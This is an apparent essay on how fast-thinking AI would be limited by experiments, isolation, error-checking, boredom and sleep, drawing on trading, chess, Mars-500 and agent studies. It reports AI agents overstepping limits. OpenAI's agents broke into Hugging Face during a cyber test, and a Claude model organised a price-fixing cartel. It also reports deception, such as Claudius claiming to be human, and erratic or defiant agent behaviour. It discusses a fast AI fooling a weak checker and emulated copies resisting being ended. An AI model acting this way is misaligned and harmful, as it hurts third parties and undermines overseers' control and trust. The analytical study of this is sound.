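Readers also argued about what limits AI research. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* disputes that computing power is the bottleneck, on the grounds that the computing available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and researchers kept finding ways to use it. A critic answered that the bottleneck is the number of experiments at nearly the size of the largest models, which hasn't grown in the same way. The critic thought extra computing would have stopped helping long ago if nobody had been allowed to run anything larger than the models of 2012. This argument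 is harder to dismiss, and if it is right, researchers would gain less from thinking faster. If an experiment takes three months by the clock, researchers at k = 50 wait more than twelve subjective years for it.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* treats the fixed supply of chips and months-long training runs as the two main obstacles to runaway progress. It finds that both would slow AI research, but that the first systems able to automate that research might still produce dramatically better ones within months. This is partly because AI software has been improving faster than research effort has grown.

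The thought experiment also bears on whether an AI company would rather have faster researchers or more of them. In the discussion, the author mentioned a rule economists use for how much is lost by splitting up work, under which N researchers do as much as N^λ researchers working together perfectly. With λ = 0.4, about the harshest value he had heard of, 50 times as many researchers would do only 4.8 times as much. If each researcher were 50 times faster instead, they would do 50 times as much, apart from any waiting for chips. At λ = 0.9, the larger staff would do about 34 times as much, so speed would have only a small advantage. The 1,000 agents working on Fermat's theorem suggest that AIs with a good shared database may lose less by splitting up work than human teams do, at least when the work divides easily.

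But running fast wouldn't help AI researchers choose the right target. An isolated AI that tested its changes only on benchmarks might become very good at the benchmarks but not much better at anything else. Finding out whether a new model is useful to doctors or engineers requires letting them use it, and they work at human speed.

### Races worth a few pounds

Arriving slightly earlier may not matter much in research, but in some financial markets it decides who gets the trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied trades on the London Stock Exchange during 43 days in 2015. When news changes the value of a share, existing offers to buy and sell it are briefly out of date. Fast traders race to take those offers, while the firms that made them race to cancel. Ordinary market data shows only who won, so the researchers obtained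 the exchange's record of all messages, including those from the losers.

There was about one race a minute in a typical large company's shares, and races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount by which the price can move. But races were so frequent that they made up about a fifth of all trading. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimated that they are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

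A person would never win one of these races, yet the fastest firms haven't taken over the stock market. Six of them accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses, but none could keep a large advantage because they could all buy the same cables, radio links and chips. The races also involve almost no thought, since trading computers react to signals by following rules that programmers wrote in advance. The results are therefore evidence of the value of reacting quickly, but not of having a year to think before each trade.

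Exchanges could also remove the advantage of speed in these races, which depends on their rule of serving whoever comes first. Budish has argued that they should instead collect orders for a short period, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then carry them out together at one price. Arriving a few millionths of a second earlier would no longer help, and traders would have to compete on price.

### Thinking longer at chess

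The value of thinking time can be measured more directly in chess. A player rated d Elo points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half. A common rule of thumb is that a chess program gains about 50 to 70 points when its thinking time doubles. At 60 points per doubling, a program with twice as long to think would score about 58.5% against an otherwise equal opponent. With ten doublings, roughly k = 1,000, it would score about 97%.

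That is a huge advantage from speed alone, but the rule overstates the gain at high speeds. In the early 1980s, Joe Condon and Ken Thompson made versions of their chess machine Belle play each other. Looking five half-moves ahead instead of four was worth more than 300 points, while going from eight to nine was worth only about 120. Today's best programs gain even less from each doubling of speed, because they draw most of their games and a player can't do better than perfect play. Hutter's point about tic-tac-toe seems to apply to harder games too, though it takes much longer to reach the limit.

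Better judgement can also outweigh extra thinking time. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) describes AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. It beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, even when Stockfish had ten times as long to think. By the 60-point rule, a tenfold time advantage is worth about 200 points, so AlphaZero's better judgement must have been worth more than that.

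All these figures are for cases where only one player gets the extra time. In a contest between AI companies, each side's speed would partly cancel the other's.

### Nine days in July

A cyberattack in July 2026 appears to show what AI agents can do when the people opposing them are slow to respond. During a test of their cyber skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI found on the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

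OpenAI, which was running the agents, took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to them, and by then the attack had been over for a week. An AI working at k = 20 would have had 180 days of thinking in those nine days.

These dates overstate how long the defenders did nothing. Companies often detect and contain an attack before they announce it, and finding out who did it can take longer than stopping it. There were also many attackers, so the incident doesn't show the effect of speed alone. Still, it supports the claim that R, the time rivals need to notice a plan and stop it, can be days even in computer security, where defenders could in principle respond in minutes.

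Defenders can use fast AI too. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 finds more software flaws than earlier models and offers it only to verified organisations. Such restrictions could let defenders find and fix many flaws before attackers get an equally good model.

Giving both sides the same speedup can still favour one of them. Suppose someone publishes a flaw in a widely used program. An attacker needs 100 hours of thinking and one hour of waiting to exploit it. The defenders need 20 hours of thinking to write a fix, and another 72 hours to test and install it. At human speed, the defenders finish after 92 hours and the attacker after 101. At k = 100, the attacker finishes in two hours and wins, because the defenders still need more than 72 hours, most of it waiting that faster thinking doesn't shorten.

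Defenders could reverse this by installing fixes automatically, or by having AI search their software for flaws before anyone publishes them. They would need to trust the AI with changes to important systems, and some may be reluctant after July.

### How long a lead lasts

A company that gets faster AI will usually have rivals trying to catch up. Suppose its AI starts thinking at k times human speed and a rival reaches the same speed T months later. By then the leader has done kT months of thinking and the rival has done T. The rival needs another (k − 1)T / k months to reach kT.

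With k = 10 and T = 3, the leader is 27 months of thought ahead. But the rival now thinks ten times as fast too, so it can do the same thinking in 2.7 months. However large k is, the rival stays no more than three months behind in calendar time, provided that self-contained thinking is all that matters and both keep the same speed from then on. A leader that uses its extra thinking to become even faster could pull further ahead. A rival that can read the leader's published results will catch up sooner, since reading a proof takes much less time than finding one.

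Rivals can now buy a lot of speed. Anthropic sells its Fable 5.2 model to any company at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price. It is harder to buy access to a model that a developer keeps to itself. In late November, nearly two months after publishing the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI still hadn't released the model that wrote them. Another leading developer might have had a similar model, though. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it used its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each, only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one.

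That race shows how much the value of a lead depends on the prize. Mathematicians give most of the credit for a theorem to whoever proves it first, so for a company that wants the publicity, it can be worth spending millions of dollars on computing to finish a few days earlier. But once the winner publishes the proof, everyone can use it, and the loser is hardly weaker than before. In trading, the winner keeps the money but has to race again a minute later.

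A three-month lead would be much more dangerous if the leader could use it to stop others from catching up. An AI that broke into its rivals' data centres could slow their research, and a company that used its lead to buy most of next year's AI chips would still be ahead after everyone else had copied its software.

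## What isolation does to people and to AI systems

A company with a three-month lead might cut its fastest AI off from the outside world so that no rival could learn what it was working on. At k = 1,000, those three months would be 250 years of thinking. Isolation that long could cause distress, such as loneliness or boredom. The AI could also lose touch with reality, because nobody would correct its mistakes and no new data would reveal them.

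An AI could avoid one of these harms but not the other. A prisoner who gets a newspaper every morning may be desperately lonely but knows what is going on. An AI that feels nothing can't be lonely, but it could spend two centuries building on an error that a colleague would have noticed within a week.

### 520 days on the way to Mars

Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, studied six healthy men who lived in a sealed set of modules in Moscow from June 2010 to November 2011. Maintenance work, exercise, simulated emergencies and dozens of experiments kept the men busy. They filled in weekly questionnaires about mood and conflict and wore wrist monitors that tracked their sleep. For most of the mission, messages to and from the controllers were delayed, as they would be on a real flight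 to Mars. An AI on Earth that thought much faster than people would also experience delays in communicating with them.

On average, the crew coped well. Their depression score rose from 1.5 out of 100 in the first quarter of the mission to 3.1 in the third, and a broader measure of bad mood hardly changed. But the men differed a lot. One reported some symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks. Two accounted for 85% of the reported conflicts, and one of them developed lasting insomnia that left him tired and often slow to react. Another two had no noticeable trouble in 17 months.

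The crew reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with one another. This is a mild version of what Cannell's critic expected from fast minds with company of their own. (The controllers also gave the orders, which can't have helped.)

Mars-500 was a mild form of isolation. Space agencies had selected the men, who each had five companions, could leave at any time and knew when the mission would end. They may also have played down their troubles to protect their chances of flying in space. At k = 1,000, an AI would experience as much time as the whole mission in twelve and a half hours.

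Antarctic winter crews are similar, but they face more danger and have less choice about leaving. In a 2008 review of research on polar expeditions, Palinkas and Suedfeld reported that about 5% of people develop a psychiatric disorder, and that others come home feeling better for the experience. Polar programmes screen their crews too, so the rate would probably be higher among people picked at random.

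### Alone in a room

Prisoners in solitary confinement have far less company and do not choose their isolation. United Nations rules prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row. A mind at k = 1,000 would experience 15 days in about 22 minutes, and one at k = 1,000,000 would do so in 1.3 seconds.

The psychologist Craig Haney interviewed 100 randomly chosen prisoners in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay, a California prison. In his 2003 account, 91% reported anxiety and 41% reported hallucinations. Isolation may not have caused all of this, because prisons often isolate people who are already mentally ill. A 2010 Colorado study followed prisoners for a year and found that those in isolation did not generally get worse compared with similar prisoners elsewhere. Critics replied that some of the comparison group had also spent time in isolation. The evidence suggests that solitary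 confinement does serious harm to some people, but researchers still disagree about how many.

Sensory deprivation also removes most of what a person can see and touch. In the early 1950s, Bexton, Heron and Scott at McGill University in Canada paid students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small lit room, wearing a translucent visor, gloves and cardboard cuffs. Most gave up within two or three days, and many saw things that weren't there.

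Suggestion probably caused some of these effects. In 1964, Orne and Scheibe took medical histories from ten people, had them sign a release form and showed them a panic button, then put them in an ordinary room for four hours. Ten others sat in the same room without these preliminaries. The first group reported much more mental disturbance, although neither group had lost any sensory input. An emulated person who had read about isolated minds going mad might likewise do worse than one who expected no harm.

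An emulation would probably inherit the effects that arise in the brain, including loneliness and, if its senses had nothing to work on, hallucinations. It would avoid others that depend on the rest of the body. *Multi-System Adaptation* attributes the Mars-500 crew's moderate insulin resistance partly to unused muscles, which an emulation wouldn't have. Sleep problems may be only partly avoidable. *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)* reports that the crew took longer to fall asleep once the confinement began. Stress may have been one cause and the lack of daylight another, and designers could fix the lack of daylight with a simulated sun.

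It would be sensible to copy one of the two untroubled crew members, but coping with 17 months among five companions is weak evidence that someone could cope with 250 years alone. Restarting the emulation from a saved copy after each subjective year would be safer. This would erase the loneliness, but also everything the emulation had learned and not written down.

### Keeping a shop for a year

Language models have no known need for company, so they are better suited to testing the loss of contact with reality. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave several models a simulated vending machine, $500 and a daily fee of $2, and let them run the business for up to 2,000 messages. Each task, such as emailing a supplier, was easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, more than twice as much as the one person who tried it. But every model had runs in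 which it stopped running the business coherently.

The trouble usually began with a small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed that the goods had arrived. When restocking failed, it could have waited a few hours, but it tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that its account was still being charged the $2 fee, and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second to refund it for goods that had in fact arrived.

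Limited memory doesn't seem to explain these failures, although the agents could see only their most recent 30,000 tokens. The day a model's memory filled up hardly predicted the day its sales stopped, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. The agents could have corrected themselves and ended most of these crises by checking the stock at the right time, but they didn't.

The best current models do much better than those older ones. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version from the company Backlund and Petersson founded, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into about $15,500 on average, and the top models showed no sign of getting worse over the year. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, which would take a person 140 to 230 days to read non-stop at five tokens a second. So a model can now stay on task for what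 would be months of human thought, at least when it has the reminder and note-taking tools that the new version provides.

An AI can stick to its goal and still behave badly, so an isolated AI that keeps its goal for centuries is reassuring only if the goal is a good one. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel when it competed against other agents, and that it sent rivals to expensive suppliers.

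In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) found subtler problems in a larger business. They gave five recent models 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 180 simulated days. Every run made money, but a simple stock-control program with no language model beat four of the five. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,000 yuan, the program with 211,000, and the other four models with between 92,000 and 148,000.

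In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the agents' decisions got worse, because the conditions and the stock had changed too. But some individual mistakes are hard to explain that way. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests for four units each of a product when the warehouse had only three left. The simulator rejected the requests, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. Five days later, it made the same four requests and then the same correction.

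That agent had daily feedback and a notebook for lessons, but it still repeated the mistake. A human manager would probably have been embarrassed enough to remember. A fast AI with fixed weights risks correcting the same error thousands of times while continuing to make it.

Contact with people doesn't always help either, because customers who want free things are a poor source of correction. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts the early days of Claudius, an AI that ran a real vending machine in Anthropic's office. It lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let the staff talk it into steep discounts. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was running so well that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he doubted people could do much better, though he has an interest in saying so. In December 2025,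 another Claude agent, running a kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal*, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish and ended up in financial ruin, as Futurism also reports.

### Left alone, or with a copy

Andon Labs also gave four models a radio station each for six months. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes how they came to behave differently despite starting with the same instructions. GPT's station stayed calm and competent. Gemini's adopted a catchphrase that appeared in 99% of its broadcasts for 84 days. Grok's repeated one weather message every three minutes for 84 days, or about 40,000 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixated on a fatal shooting in the news, spent the rest of its budget on protest songs and eventually tried to quit. When Andon Labs sent automated messages of encouragement, it became more defiant.

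The models running these stations had contact with the outside world through news and listeners, but they had no editor. A language model produces each new passage from the text it already has, so a phrase it repeats becomes more likely to come up again unless something interrupts it. However, the experiment had only one station per model, and Claude's station became more stable after Andon Labs switched it to a newer model. The drift may therefore reflect those particular models and the simple software around them more than AI in general.

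In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. He gave them a memory that lasted between sessions and ran each model three times, for ten sessions each time. The agent gave itself a project in seven of the 18 runs, experimented on itself in four, and philosophised about its own nature in the other seven. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy.

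Two of these runs show what can happen without outside checks. One o3 agent invented a variation on an ant-inspired search method, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it checked the code by reasoning through it. It found four bugs but couldn't know how many it had missed.

A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next session by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its own notes. It then decided that this was consistent with its nature after all, and replaced its prediction with a vaguer one that was easier to fulfil. People also explain away failed predictions like this, but a colleague is often there to object.

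Ten sessions is a short time, and the instructions invited introspection by telling each agent that it existed in cycles. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data rather than real self-awareness. The models also differed in how often they wrote to the human operator, from fewer than one message per run for o3 to more than eight for Claude Sonnet 4. This could reflect a difference in sociability, but it could equally reflect a habit of asking the user for instructions.

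Giving an isolated AI a copy of itself to talk to doesn't solve the problem. In 2025, Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4, when left to talk freely, usually turned to consciousness and then often to gratitude and spiritual themes. Some conversations ended in emoji or near silence. A person would probably have changed the subject, but a copy has the same tendency and responds in kind. If each reply strengthened a shared tendency by 10%, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies.

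### Learning from one's own output

The agents described so far had fixed weights. A model that trains on its own writing could go wrong more permanently. Researchers call this model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on text, used it to write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this for several generations. The later models first lost rare information and then began to write nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

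Sampling explains much of the loss. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a rare disease, and each generation learns only from 10,000 documents written by the one before. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is about 37%. If a few happen to mention it, the next generation will probably mention it more often, but once no document mentions it, later generations can't learn about it. After ten generations, the mentions will have vanished in about 84% of cases.

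That experiment mostly threw away the original data, which developers have no reason to do. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the old data and added the new text to it, their models did not collapse. In their simplest mathematical model, if each new set of data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times the first generation's error. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's.

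An isolated AI could therefore avoid collapse by bringing a good library and continuing to learn from it, though this wouldn't correct any errors already in the library.

### A check inside the box

Some isolated systems improve a great deal. AlphaZero could learn chess by playing only against itself because the rules determined who won each game. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and solve its own programming puzzles, and checked the answers by running the code. The model got better at coding and mathematics without any puzzles written by people, although it had first learned from a large amount of human text. Anthropic's agents could work on Fermat's Last Theorem without a researcher directing them because Lean rejected any step that didn't follow.

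In each case, the correction came from inside the computer and didn't depend on the system's own opinion of its work. The value of such a check is easy to estimate. Suppose an argument has n steps that must all be right, each step has a chance e of being wrong, and a checker catches a share c of the errors so that the AI can redo those steps. The chance that the finished argument is sound is roughly

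(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With 1,000 steps and a 1% chance of error in each, the results are:

| Share of errors the checker catches | Chance that all 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Checking for errors matters more when an AI thinks faster. If an AI runs k times as fast as a person, takes s steps per subjective hour, and hears from the outside world every D clock hours, it takes skD steps between messages. If each step has a chance e of containing an error and a checker catches a fraction c of errors, about skD × e(1 − c) errors go uncaught between messages. With a 1% error rate, one step per subjective hour and one message a day, a person with no checker makes about one uncaught error every four days. An AI at k = 1,000 makes 240 a day, and it would need a checker that catches 99.9% of errors to match the person's rate.

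The faster mind also gets a thousand times as much done each day, so its error rate per step is no higher. But later steps may depend on earlier ones. A mistake in the first hour of developing a single theory can spoil everything that follows, whereas a wrong answer to one of thousands of separate puzzles spoils only that puzzle.

A fast AI also gets many more chances to fool a weak checker, whether or not it is trying to. If a wrong answer has one chance in a thousand of passing, an AI that submits a thousand different wrong answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. The checker also has to test the right thing, since Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. So isolation is useful only if the check is reliable enough for the amount of searching the AI will do and success is defined correctly.

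Chess, proofs and many kinds of software can meet this condition, but predictions of how customers, voters or enemy generals will behave can't, because the answer depends on what people outside the computer do.

### Can a machine get bored?

A learning system that never tired of what it already knew might not learn much, even with a good checker. In Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou argues that autonomous learners need boredom. He defines boredom by its function, which is to alert an agent that its situation isn't engaging enough and push it to do something else. Without it, an agent might learn the same fact over and over or sit idle. If boredom is just this function, then any machine with the function has boredom.

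He also warns that bored machines might misbehave, as bored people have by setting forests on fire and stealing a tank. A confined superintelligence would have to be kept entertained, because its desire for new things might grow faster than the supply.

Some of the vending and radio results support his claim that agents need something like this. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. Grok's station repeated its weather message for 84 days, far longer than any human presenter would have.

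Engineers have been building such a function for decades. In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to give machines what he called curiosity and boredom. In a common version, the system predicts what it will see next and receives a reward equal to the square of its error. A lamp that blinks in a fixed pattern is rewarding at first. Once the system can predict the pattern, the reward falls to zero and the system looks for something else. The method can fail when the system encounters something that never becomes predictable, such as a television showing random noise, which some agents have stopped to watch indefinitely. To fix this, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of the errors.

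None of this is evidence that the system suffers. The signal is a number used to change the system's weights during training, and whether it is positive or negative is partly an arbitrary choice. Suppose the reward for novelty runs from 0 to 1. If the developers subtract 1 from it at every step, the system never gets a positive reward, only penalties for familiarity. Yet in a task of fixed length, its best strategy stays the same. We could read the original numbers as small pleasures and the shifted ones as constant irritation, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the system feels either.

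Elpidorou could accept this and keep his warning, since an agent doesn't have to feel bored to abandon a dull job. An AI that learned in training to seek novelty might be a poor night watchman. But his examples of arson and theft come from people, who find boredom unpleasant, and a curiosity signal is no particular reason to expect cruelty from an AI.

A model's descriptions of its own boredom aren't much better as evidence. In one Vending-Bench run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly concluded that its business had failed. After hundreds of identical messages telling it to continue, it wrote pleas for something to do and complaints of existential dread. It then began to narrate its story in the third person, as a listless agent staring into a digital void. In the course of the story, the agent reread an old email, worked out from the date that its goods had arrived and went back to selling snacks.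 The writing sounds like fiction because models learn from fiction. It might also reflect some inner state, but nobody has a test that could tell the difference.

A system with a curiosity signal would need new material sooner if it thought faster. If a library would take ten years to become predictable at human speed, it would become predictable to a system at k = 1,000 in under four days. The system could then make up its own problems, which would work well in mathematics, or look for new data outside.

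## Whether a fast AI would need sleep or rest

Reading a library in four days is of little use to a mind that can't retain what it reads. Sleep helps people retain what they learn, and without it they become slow and careless. If a mind running at k = 1,000 needed sleep as often as a person does, it would have to stop to sleep after every 58 seconds of clock time.

### What sleep does for brains

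Neuroscientists have proposed several functions for sleep, and more than one may be right. The best known is consolidation, the process by which recent experience becomes lasting memory or skill. The brain's hippocampus records the day's events quickly, while its neocortex learns slowly and holds general knowledge for years. During deep sleep, the hippocampus replays recent patterns of activity and the neocortex gradually absorbs them. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes consolidation as lossy, since the neocortex keeps general patterns and drops much of the detail.

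Even at the start, the brain may not replay experiences exactly as they happened. *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* proposes that the brain makes up typical examples and replays those, because storing every experience would be impractical. A child who has met forty dogs would replay something like an average dog. This fits evidence that sleep helps infants and adults generalise to new cases. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel suggested in 2021 that strange dreams also help the brain generalise, because their odd variations on the day's events keep it from learning those events too exactly. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) notes that his theory predicts that a lack of sleep harms generalisation more than memorisation.

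Another account, proposed by Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli, is that deep sleep weakens all the connections between neurons by the same proportion. Learning during the day strengthens many of these connections, and if this went on indefinitely, they would use too much energy and have no room left to grow stronger. If sleep weakens a strong connection from 8 to 4 and a weak one from 4 to 2, the first is still twice as strong as the second, so the brain keeps the pattern and regains room to learn.

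Sleep may also help clear waste from the brain. In 2013, Lulu Xie, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues reported that the spaces between cells in mouse brains widened during sleep and that fluid flushed out waste proteins faster. But in 2024, a group at Imperial College London reported that a dye left the brains of mice more slowly during sleep. Researchers still disagree about whether sleep speeds up waste removal.

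### What an emulated person would inherit

In a talk on whole-brain emulation, Hanson says that building an emulation would require good enough models of how each type of brain cell turns input signals into output signals and changes its internal state. An emulation built this way would need replay and synapse resetting as much as the original brain did, because both consist of signals and changes inside cells. It wouldn't need cleaning, because simulated cells produce no waste.

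A detailed brain emulation might still feel sleepy, because it might include adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain during waking and makes people drowsy. Engineers could hold adenosine at its morning level, which would work like a perfect dose of caffeine. But the emulation would then feel alert while its unconsolidated memories piled up, and it might not notice its judgement getting worse.

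If engineers didn't remove the need for sleep, the simulated brain would sleep as fast as it did everything else. Sleeping eight hours in every 24 would take up a third of its time at any speed, and at k = 1,000 those eight hours would pass in 29 seconds. An emulation defending a computer network during a ten-minute attack would live through about seven days and spend more than three minutes of the attack asleep. In a longer contest, its human opponents would also sleep for a third of the time, so its advantage over them would still be a thousand to one. But a rival AI that ran at the same speed and never slept would do 50% more thinking.

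Fast sleep would help even an emulation that chose to live at human speed. After 16 hours with its friends, it could speed up to k = 1,000, get eight subjective hours of sleep in 29 seconds, and return to human speed. It would be awake for about 24 hours a day, though its friends would be asleep for eight of them.

Copying offers a way to avoid sleep. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines employers training one emulated person for a job and then making a million copies. He assumes engineers will be able to copy brains long before they can redesign them, so emulated workers would get tired much as we do. But many of them are spurs, his term for copies that do one short task and then end or retire. If an employer saves a worker's state after a holiday and a good night's sleep, every spur made from it starts work rested and can stop before it gets tired.

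As with restarting a lonely emulation from a saved copy, the worker loses memories. An employer could compromise by letting one copy in a thousand sleep and carry on. If 1,000 copies each work for 16 hours and one of them then sleeps for eight, sleep takes up only 0.05% of the time, but the surviving worker remembers only one of the thousand days. This would suit work that uses a skill the worker already has, such as answering tax questions, but it would be a poor way to develop a new theory, where each day's thinking builds on the last.

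The workers might also object to being ended. Hanson doesn't expect copies to resist, but *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, calls ending them a potentially huge source of conflict, since each copy would be fully aware. The review accepts that copies with only enough computing time for their tasks would have little chance to plan a revolt. A worker may see being ended as losing the memory of an afternoon if he thinks of all the copies as himself. Otherwise he will see it as dying, and would probably rather sleep.

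### Networks that forget

Artificial neural networks don't get drowsy, but those that keep learning have a problem that sleep may solve in brains. Training on a new task can overwrite the weights that an old task relied on, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* explains that this can leave a network unable to do the old task at all.

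A network with two weights can show how this happens. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. The old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, which the network already does. The new task is to output 0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Training on the new task alone lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1, so the network now outputs 1 on the old task. Weights of 0 and 2 would give the right output on both tasks, and training that alternates between them will find those weights.

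Researchers call this alternation interleaved training, and some first thought of it as an approximation of what the brain does during sleep. It requires keeping the old data, though. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* mentions two other remedies, freezing the connections that matter most for old tasks and having a second model generate imitations of the old data. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) notes that such imitations prevent forgetting surprisingly efficiently, at least in toy problems.

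Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, used a method that resembled biological sleep more closely. Between periods of training, they took a network offline and fed it noise. A simple rule borrowed from neuroscience adjusted each connection according to the activity of the units at either end, without using correct answers. The noise set off patterns of activity from earlier tasks, and the network recovered skills it had forgotten. This suggests that traces of the old skills had survived the new training in the network's weights, and that replay could strengthen them.

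### Putting language models to sleep

Researchers have recently used the word "sleep" for several different things that language models can do. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, used it for thinking ahead. A model often has a document or some code long before the user asks a question, and normally does nothing in the meantime. Lin and colleagues had models use that time to draw conclusions from the material and rewrite it in a more useful form.

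They tested this by splitting mathematics problems into background and question. Models that had worked through the background in advance reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived. When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that tokens produced while a user waits cost ten times as much as others. Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. On the easier set of problems, models allowed to think longest after seeing the question did slightly better without preparation, perhaps because the extra notes distracted them.

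This is a good use of idle time, but it doesn't show that a model needs idle time. A fast mind waiting for people to reply could also prepare for their likely answers.

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure more like a nap. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When the model in the paper reached its limit, it stopped taking input, processed the text several more times and stored information from it in a small set of weights that change quickly. It then cleared the text and had to answer questions about it using only those weights.

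In one task, the model saw four rows of zeros and ones and had to predict the beginning of each row after 32 steps of a fixed rule. Its accuracy was about 10% after one pass over the text, about 20% after two and over 30% after three or four. On word problems that needed six arithmetic operations, four passes raised one model's accuracy from 42% to 62%. With eight operations, the same model improved only from 21% to 27%, so it still failed most of the hardest problems after longer sleep. The extra passes also slowed training roughly in proportion to their number. Because they are ordinary computation, faster hardware would shorten the model's sleep as well as its thinking.

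Behrouz and colleagues wanted language models to learn more permanently. They compare current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their lives before the illness but can't form new memories. Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the model gains a small set of new weights in a part of the network that changes slowly, and trains them to reproduce what the faster-changing part has recently learned. The older weights stay frozen, so the new knowledge doesn't overwrite them. The faster part is then free to learn something else. In the second stage, which they call dreaming, the model writes practice material for itself. A separate copy of the model trains on each piece, and the model receives a reward if the copy improves.

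In one test, models answered questions about facts in a passage they could no longer see. The original model answered 32% correctly. Ordinary training on the passage raised this to 33%, and the best version of the sleep method raised it to 49%. Without dreaming, the sleep method reached only 36%. An earlier method in which models write their own training material had already reached 47%, so most of the sleep method's gain seems to come from training on self-written material.

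The results on forgetting are better evidence of the value of consolidation. Behrouz and colleagues taught models two unfamiliar languages, one after the other. A model that only kept the lessons in its context window lost most of what it had gained, while one with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it studied each language alone. These experiments used fairly small models, and nobody knows whether the method would keep working over years of learning.

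Speed could make that harder. Each sleep adds weights to the slower layers or uses some that the designers had reserved. An AI at k = 1,000 that slept once every subjective day would sleep a thousand times every clock day, so it would run out of spare capacity a thousand times sooner than the same AI at human speed.

### Agents that dream on a schedule

Companies already sell offline memory processing. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a feature for its agents that it also calls dreaming. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and saved notes, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the notes. OpenAI introduced a similar feature in June. Torres's *ChatGPT Now Builds Better Memory by 'Dreaming' Between Chats* (2026) reports that ChatGPT reviews a user's past conversations in idle moments and stores the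 important facts.

An agent's notes can need a sleep-like review. In Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), a Claude model playing Pokémon Red has to cross a mountain through a cave. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports that the model had wrongly noted that a building by the cave's entrance was on the far side of the mountain, so whenever it left the building, it believed it had already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. In another run that started from the same notes, the model first "dreamed", which meant comparing the notes with the exact log of the session. It found the mistake, went straight back into the cave and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps.

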